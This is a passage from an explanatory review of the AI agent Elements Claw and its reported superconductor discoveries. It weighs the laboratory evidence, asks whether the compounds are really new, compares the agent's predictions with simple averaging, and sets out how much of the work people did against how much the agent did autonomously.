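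The team's rule about the rhenium layers suggests that vanadium may weaken superconductivity without any magnetism, by disturbing the electrons that pair. Written with twelve atoms each, the known superconductor ZrRe2 is Zr4Re8, the weaker superconductor is Zr4VRe7, and the failure is Zr4V2Re6, so superconductivity gets weaker as vanadium replaces rhenium. But the quantum calculation should have picked up such a change, and its result was favourable. Unless vanadium and rhenium have swapped sites in the real crystal, the cause must be something the calculation leaves out, and magnetism is a good candidate.

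Two experiments would help test the magnetic explanation. Measuring the sample's magnetic susceptibility well above 10 K would show whether it contains magnetic atoms, whose response to a field grows in a characteristic way as the temperature falls. The team could also replace vanadium with niobium or tantalum, which have the same number of outer electrons but are much less likely to be magnetic. If Zr2NbRe3 formed the same structure and superconducted, the magnetic explanation would look much stronger.

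The failure also counts against the team's claim that Elements-C can account for the differences between calculations and real samples, since the classifier gave this compound as high a confidence score as any on the shortlist.

The agreement between the three methods was also weaker evidence than it seems. Elements-T learned from quantum calculations, so it was likely to agree with another quantum calculation. Only the Elements-C classifier could have provided a separate check based on experiments, and its prediction matched the theory. The classifier may still catch other false positives, but it missed this one, which is the team's clearest case of theory and experiment disagreeing.

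### Hf21Re25 and the missing 97%

Hf21Re25 is the weakest of the four announced discoveries. Its superconducting transition is real, since the resistance falls to zero at 2 K and a magnetic signal appears at about 2.5 K. But only 3% of the sample's volume shields out the magnetic field, so it is unclear which part of the sample produces the transition.

Li and colleagues report that the Hf21Re25 sample is more than 95% pure, so impurities could make up as much as 5% of it, which is more than the 3% that superconducts. They treat that 3% as evidence of bulk superconductivity, but treat 1% in Zr2VRe3 as evidence of an impurity. The resistance of Hf21Re25 does reach zero and that of Zr2VRe3 doesn't, but a continuous path of superconducting impurity through the Hf21Re25 sample could explain the difference.

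The compound was also hard to make. When the team melted hafnium and rhenium in the formula's 21:25 ratio, they got a mixture of Hf21Re25 and HfRe2, a superconductor with a higher Tc. They tried five other hafnium-to-rhenium ratios, from 1:1 to 1.4:1, and got the purest sample at 1.2:1.

That recipe supplies 30 hafnium atoms for every 25 of rhenium, nine more than in the formula Hf21Re25. If all the extra hafnium had remained as metal, it would make up about 16% of the sample, but the team found only a trace of hafnium metal. Some of the extra hafnium may have been lost in the arc or have reacted with oxygen. Some may also have replaced rhenium in the main crystal, which would be hard to detect with X-rays and would mean that the crystal is not exactly Hf21Re25.

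The team points out that leftover hafnium can't be the source of the superconductivity because it superconducts only below 0.12 K. Leftover HfRe2 is a more plausible source, but it should superconduct at a higher temperature than 2.5 K unless it is unusually disordered or has an unusual composition. The zero resistance also favours the compound as the source, because superconducting grains scattered at random need to fill roughly a sixth of a solid to form a continuous path, and 3% would not normally be enough. An impurity could still bring the resistance to zero by collecting along the boundaries between grains, as impurities in cast metal often do.

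The measurement temperature may also explain the low shielding. The team measured the sample down to about 2 K, only half a degree below its magnetic Tc. A magnetic field penetrates further into a superconductor near its Tc, but under a standard approximation, the penetration depth in a uniform sample would increase by only about 30% at these temperatures. This effect could reduce the shielding to 3% only if the grains were about a micrometre across or smaller, much finer than ordinary hand-ground powder.

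An uneven sample is a more likely explanation. The resistance falls over a full degree, from 3 K to 2 K, so different regions evidently have different Tc values. Much of the sample may superconduct only below 2 K. If so, the shielding fraction would keep rising on further cooling, and Hf21Re25 would be a bulk superconductor that the team didn't measure at low enough temperatures. If the fraction stayed at 3% down to 0.5 K, an impurity would be the better explanation.

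### HfZrRe as a control

The team melted HfZrRe under the same conditions as the other samples, and it separated into several phases, as the agent's stability check had predicted. This result is useful because testing only the favoured compounds would not show whether the rejected ones would have worked too.

HfZrRe's separation is a fairly weak test of the stability estimates, because a compound that separates in a single arc melt may be unstable or may need a different recipe. Hf21Re25 also separated when the team first melted its elements in the ratio given by its formula, but they believed in that compound and tried five more ratios until they had a nearly pure sample. They apparently tried HfZrRe only once.

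HfZrRe also tests only stability. The team made no compound that the agent had predicted to be stable but unlikely to superconduct. All the laboratory evidence about superconductivity therefore comes from compounds that the models predicted would superconduct, and it does not show how many superconductors the models miss. Making two or three stable rhenium compounds with a low predicted Tc would have been an easy way to check whether the predictions do better than picking compounds from this family at random.

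### What specific heat would settle

Li and colleagues report no measurements of specific heat, the amount of heat needed to warm a sample by one degree. This would be the most useful measurement to add, because every part of a sample contributes to it in proportion to its amount. A thin superconducting path can bring a sample's measured resistance to zero, and a superconducting surface layer can shield a non-superconducting interior from a magnetic field, but neither would produce the specific heat of a sample that superconducts throughout.

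In an ordinary metal, the electrons contribute an amount γT, where T is the temperature and γ is a constant for the material. When the metal becomes a superconductor, this contribution jumps. For a conventional superconductor with weak coupling, BCS theory gives the size of the jump at Tc as

jump = 1.43 × γ × Tc × f

where f is the share of the sample that superconducts. If all of Hf21Re25 superconducts, the electrons' contribution should rise by 143% at the transition, which is easy to see. If only 3% does, it should rise by about 4% and would be hard to find at all.

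For Hf21Re25, the measurement would have to extend well below 2 K to capture the whole transition. Many low-temperature laboratories have refrigerators that reach about 0.4 K using helium-3, a rare form of helium. The same test would show whether HfZr3Re8 and Hf3ZrRe8 superconduct throughout, despite shielding only 24%, and whether the superconducting fraction of Zr4VRe7 is closer to 57% or 100%.

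Electron microscopy would be a good complement because it can map the elements in a polished slice. It would show whether Zr3ScRe8 kept its scandium, how evenly vanadium is spread through Zr4VRe7, and whether another compound lines the grain boundaries in Hf21Re25. These checks are least necessary for Zr3ScRe8 and HfZrRe4. In both materials, resistance falls to zero fairly sharply, and the magnetic signal comes from more than 90% of the volume, which a trace impurity could not produce.

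## What was new and what people decided

The laboratory tests show that most of the samples superconduct. They can't confirm the claims that made headlines, which were that the compounds are new, that the agent found them autonomously, and that it was the first AI agent to discover superconductors.

### Two atoms of rhenium for each partner

Five of the six superconducting samples are close relatives of ZrRe2 and HfRe2, which physicists have known as superconductors for decades. Those two compounds have two rhenium atoms for every atom of zirconium or hafnium, and the new formulas have the same ratio of rhenium to other metals. HfZrRe4 has four rhenium atoms and two others (one hafnium and one zirconium), while Zr3ScRe8 has eight rhenium atoms and four others (three zirconium and one scandium).

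The pattern is easiest to see with twelve atoms in every formula:

| Compound | With twelve atoms | Difference from a known superconductor |
|---|---|---|
| ZrRe2 | Zr4Re8 | None |
| HfRe2 | Hf4Re8 | None |
| HfZr3Re8 | (HfZr3)Re8 | Hafnium takes one zirconium place in four |
| HfZrRe4 | (Hf2Zr2)Re8 | Hafnium takes half the zirconium places |
| Hf3ZrRe8 | (Hf3Zr)Re8 | Hafnium takes three zirconium places in four |
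| Zr3ScRe8 | (Zr3Sc)Re8 | Scandium takes one zirconium place in four |
| Zr4VRe7 | Zr4(VRe7) | Vanadium takes one rhenium place in eight |

Li and colleagues marked both parent compounds, HfRe2 and ZrRe2, as known superconductors on their map of the hafnium–zirconium–rhenium system. Of the 55 formulas on the map that contain all three elements, three lie on the straight line between the parent compounds, and those are the three the agent recommended.

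This counts in the tools' favour, because nobody directed the search to that line. But hafnium and zirconium are among the most similar metals, so a chemist looking for low-risk candidates could have chosen the same line. In April, Li and colleagues also called these three materials "substitutional solid solutions", which implies that they keep the structure of a parent crystal.

Hf21Re25 is also close to the family, though its ratio of hafnium to rhenium is different. Li and colleagues cite a 1986 paper on its zirconium counterpart, Zr21Re25. The paper's title describes a crystal containing thick columns of the MgZn2 type, which is the structure of ZrRe2 and HfRe2.

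In the preprint, Li and colleagues give Zr4VRe7 and Zr3ScRe8 the symmetry label P6/mmm, which doesn't match the MgZn2 structure's label, P6₃/mmc. If P6/mmm is correct, the new compounds arrange their atoms differently from ZrRe2, and the case for novelty is stronger. A labelling error seems more likely, since the compositions and the hexagonal cells both fit the known family. Comparing the X-ray patterns of Zr3ScRe8 and ZrRe2 would show whether they share a structure.

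### A prediction without AI

Older tables of superconductors list a Tc of roughly 6 to 7 K for ZrRe2, roughly 5 to 6 K for HfRe2, and near 4 K for ScRe2. The highest Tc among the new compounds, 6.5 K, is therefore not a clear improvement on ZrRe2.

These older values also allow a very simple prediction, which is to average the parents in proportion to how much of each goes into the mixture. With round values of 6.5, 5.5 and 4 K for the three parents, the estimate for Zr3ScRe8 is

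(3 × 6.5 + 1 × 4) ÷ 4 = 5.9 K

| Compound | Average of parents (K) | Measured Tc (K) |
|---|---|---|
| HfZr3Re8 | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| HfZrRe4 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Hf3ZrRe8 | 5.8 | 5.7 |
| Zr3ScRe8 | 5.9 | 6.5 |

The largest error from averaging is 0.6 K. Elements-T predicted more than 9 K for Zr3ScRe8, so it was off by at least 2.5 K. Some of the agreement between averaging and measurement is luck, because laboratories' transition temperatures for the parent compounds differ by up to 1 K. Averaging also fails for many alloys and can't be used for a compound without known parents, whereas Elements-T can take any crystal. But for these four compounds, which have known parents, Elements-T did worse than simple averaging despite its billion parameters.

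The comparison also changes how to read the success rate of six samples out of seven, or four materials out of five if the three hafnium–zirconium mixtures count as one. A mixture of two similar superconductors with the same structure will usually superconduct too, so the mixtures were easy tests, and Zr3ScRe8 was not much harder. Of the three harder tests, Zr4VRe7 clearly superconducts, Zr2VRe3 failed, and Hf21Re25 is still uncertain.

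### In what sense the compounds are new

The team can reasonably reply that apparently nobody had reported these compositions as superconductors, and that the agent proposed a structure for each one before the team made a sample. Researchers in this field also count compositions. SuperCon lists the same compound separately at different doping levels, so all six samples would qualify as new by its conventions. Zr4VRe7 has a further claim to novelty because vanadium replaces some of the rhenium, and a substitution there is more likely to destroy superconductivity than to preserve it.

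The materials are therefore new in composition but not in kind. Chang went further and wrote of "four previously unknown compounds", which is wrong for Hf21Re25 because it already had an entry in MPDS. The team was the first to report that it may superconduct.

Even the claim about compositions depends on a literature search that may miss work in languages other than English. This is a concern for rhenium because Soviet metallurgists studied its alloys intensively and published much of the work in Russian. A specialist could check the old alloy literature for mixtures of ZrRe2 and HfRe2 in a few days.

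### Who made which decision

The headlines also said that the AI worked "autonomously". The preprint is detailed enough to divide most of the work between the agent and the people using it:

| Part of the search | What the agent did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Starting material | Predicted a Tc for every crystal | Chose the databases |
| Published papers | Retrieved papers and sorted the crystals | Checked every positive by hand |
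| Choice of chemical system | Ran the classifier, drew a map, suggested zirconium | Asked for the map, then for zirconium's best partner |
| Shortlist of 53 | Applied the filters | Specified all seven filters and their order |
| Hafnium–zirconium–rhenium | Generated, checked and ranked structures | Decided to make the top three, and HfZrRe as a control |
| Relatives of earlier successes | Searched the 68,000 candidates | Set the two criteria for a relative |
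| Laboratory | Nothing | Everything |

Li and colleagues print the conversation that produced the shortlist of 53, in which the user gives five instructions. The agent takes its most independent step after the second, when it suggests looking more closely at zirconium compounds. The user follows that suggestion and later specifies the filters, including separate rules for crystals from MPDS and from the kagome database.

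An experienced chemist, or someone who had talked to one, wrote these instructions. They cover problems that a newcomer would not think of, such as database entries for forms that exist only at high temperature. The agent saved the user a good deal of programming, but the user decided what to ask at each turn. Li and colleagues add that the conversations they show are samples and that the real process took many more exchanges.

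People also shaped the search before it began. Some of the crystals the agent chose from, including Zr2VRe3, came from a 2025 database of superconductors with a kagome lattice, the pattern that rhenium forms in these compounds. An L. Wang and an S. Jin helped create the database, apparently the same Lihong Wang and Shifeng Jin who made and measured the samples for Elements Claw. If so, their laboratory was already interested in this type of structure and had helped supply the agent's candidates.

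People did all the laboratory work, including adjusting the recipe for Hf21Re25 and proposing why Zr2VRe3 failed. 赵 writes that the agent can design experimental plans, but Li and colleagues describe the recipes and measurements as their own work. They say the agent's part in synthesis was to judge from papers whether ordinary equipment would be enough.

### What "autonomously" refers to

Li and colleagues also use the word "autonomously", but mostly in a narrower sense: the agent plans and executes actions autonomously "in response to user instructions". This is accurate for a system that receives a request, picks the tools, writes the code and returns a table. They also mention human oversight and prompting in their introduction, and they call the approach "human interactive discovery" in the abstract of the April version. They omit that phrase from a later abstract but keep "autonomously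 orchestrated", so people who read only the abstract now learn less about the human role.

The news reports applied "autonomously" to the result instead of the steps. 凤凰网科技 credited the agent with verifying the four compounds by experiment, but people did that work using an arc furnace. TMTPost uses "autonomously" only in its headline. Its article says that the agent predicts candidates and that the four compounds have been made and confirmed.

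It is fair to say that people directed the search and the agent carried out much of the analysis. The team could easily have tested whether the agent could do more by giving it one goal, such as finding an unreported superconductor that can be made in an arc furnace, and not replying until it named a compound. Publishing the full log of that run, including every human message, would have let readers judge how autonomous the agent was.

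### Earlier searches that ended in a laboratory

DAMO Academy calls Elements Claw the industry's first agent of its kind, and the photo caption in Chang's article states as fact that it is the first AI agent able to discover superconductors. 赵 quotes a more careful claim from Rong Yu, who leads the academy's work on AI for science. He called the four compounds the first superconductors that an AI agent found and that experiments then confirmed.

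The claim would be false if "AI agent" meant any machine-learning system. In 2023, Pogue and colleagues published *Closed-loop superconducting materials discovery*, in which a model suggested compounds, chemists made and tested them, and the results were added to the model's training data. Over four rounds, they found a new superconductor made of zirconium, indium and nickel, as well as five known ones that were missing from the training data. They reported that the feedback more than doubled their success rate.

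The older project went further than Elements Claw on this point. The *ElementsClaw* abstract presents the agent as a general strategy for "closed-loop" discovery, but the team describes no round in which laboratory results retrained a model. The first compounds influenced the search through the researchers, who used them to set the criteria that led to Zr3ScRe8.

Gibson and colleagues described a workflow in 2025 that resembles the large screening. Their neural networks predict the whole spectral function, from which the Allen–Dynes formula gives Tc. They started with more than a million candidate structures and ended with several hundred that full quantum calculations supported. Laboratory work then confirmed superconductivity in two previously unreported compounds. Unlike Li and colleagues, they checked the neural networks' predictions with quantum calculations before making the final list,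 so each entry has better support than a typical member of the 68,000.

A third case, about as recent as Elements Claw, comes from SuperC, an international consortium that aims to find a room-temperature superconductor by 2033. Aalto University's *Researchers identify new superconductors, unlocking process that could yield thousands more* describes how SuperC's members used machine learning to narrow down combinations of elements and ran detailed calculations on the promising ones. A group at Rice University then made two of them, YRu3B2 and LuRu3B2, and confirmed that they superconduct. Both materials also contain a kagome lattice, made of ruthenium.

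Päivi Törmä, who leads SuperC, says researchers have found over 7,000 superconductors, mostly by luck, and predicted only about 20 from theory. Tran and colleagues count dozens of predicted compounds that laboratories later confirmed, so Törmä's figure may be too low or based on a stricter definition. By either count, a handful of confirmed predictions is a respectable result for one project, provided they are real predictions and not small changes to a known compound.

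These projects confirmed similar numbers of compounds: one for Pogue and colleagues, two for Gibson and colleagues, two for SuperC, and three or four for Elements Claw, depending on whether Hf21Re25 counts. Neither these numbers nor the success rates are a sound basis for ranking the projects. A team can raise its success rate by staying closer to known superconductors, and Elements Claw's team stayed very close. A fairer comparison would include how far each compound is from its nearest known relative, but there is no agreed way to measure that.

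### The same four tools, a year earlier

Much of Elements Claw's toolkit also had a predecessor at Renmin University. *InvDesFlow* (Han, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) combined a generator of crystal structures, a classifier for superconductors, a model of formation energy and a predictor of Tc. Elements-G, Elements-C, Elements-E and Elements-T do the same four jobs. The two papers apparently share an author, Hao Sun.

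Han and colleagues trained their generator on only 105 conventional superconductors. It proposed crystals that were not in existing databases, and 74 of these passed every model with a predicted Tc of at least 15 K. The team picked three for full quantum calculations and found two stable. These were B5CN2, with a calculated Tc of 15.9 K at normal pressure, and B4CN3, with a calculated Tc of 24.1 K at 5 gigapascals. The team did not synthesize any of the 74. They call all 74 thermodynamically stable, but this mainly means the predicted formation energies are below zero.

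InvDesFlow handled two things better than its successor. Han and colleagues trained its classifier with magnetic materials and insulators as examples of non-superconductors. Elements-C had no such examples by design, which may help explain its high scores for rare-earth compounds and Zr2VRe3. Han and colleagues also let the atoms of each generated crystal settle before judging its stability, a step that Li and colleagues don't mention.

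Elements Claw's team went beyond InvDesFlow by testing predictions in the laboratory and by using language models to read papers and run the tools on request. InvDesFlow is a fixed workflow in which no language model chooses the next step, and the same appears to be true of the searches by Pogue and colleagues, Gibson and colleagues and SuperC.

Rong may still be right in a narrow sense. Elements Claw may be the first system that used a language model to call the tools and read the literature, and that led to superconductors a laboratory confirmed. Nobody can fully prove this, since an earlier case might turn up, but none of the searches described here contradicts it.

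The claim to be first depends entirely on the agent layer, which the team never compared with a plain script. If a script would have found the same compounds, Elements Claw would still be the first of its kind, but that would matter much less.

### Since July 2026

The team presented the work at ICML in the summer of 2026. As of early December, the preprint did not appear to have been published in a journal, and no other laboratory appeared to have published results from its own samples of the four compounds. The longer Chinese reports quote only Rong Yu and Wenbing Huang of Renmin University, who both co-wrote the preprint. Almost all the public information about the work so far comes from the team itself.

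Five months is a short time in this field, so the lack of independent confirmation is not evidence against the results. Any group with an arc furnace and a cryostat that reaches 2 K could make and test HfZrRe4, but it would have little reason to, because the compound superconducts at about the temperature its parent compounds would suggest and confirming this would barely be enough for a paper. Hf21Re25 would be more worthwhile to test, because its bulk superconductivity is still in doubt.

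The open database gives outsiders a more interesting way to test the agent. No group appears to have reported a superconductor from it yet. Finding a superconductor that contains no rhenium and has no close superconducting relative would test the predictions better than finding another mixture from the ZrRe2 family. Several failures in a row would be just as informative if chemists published them.
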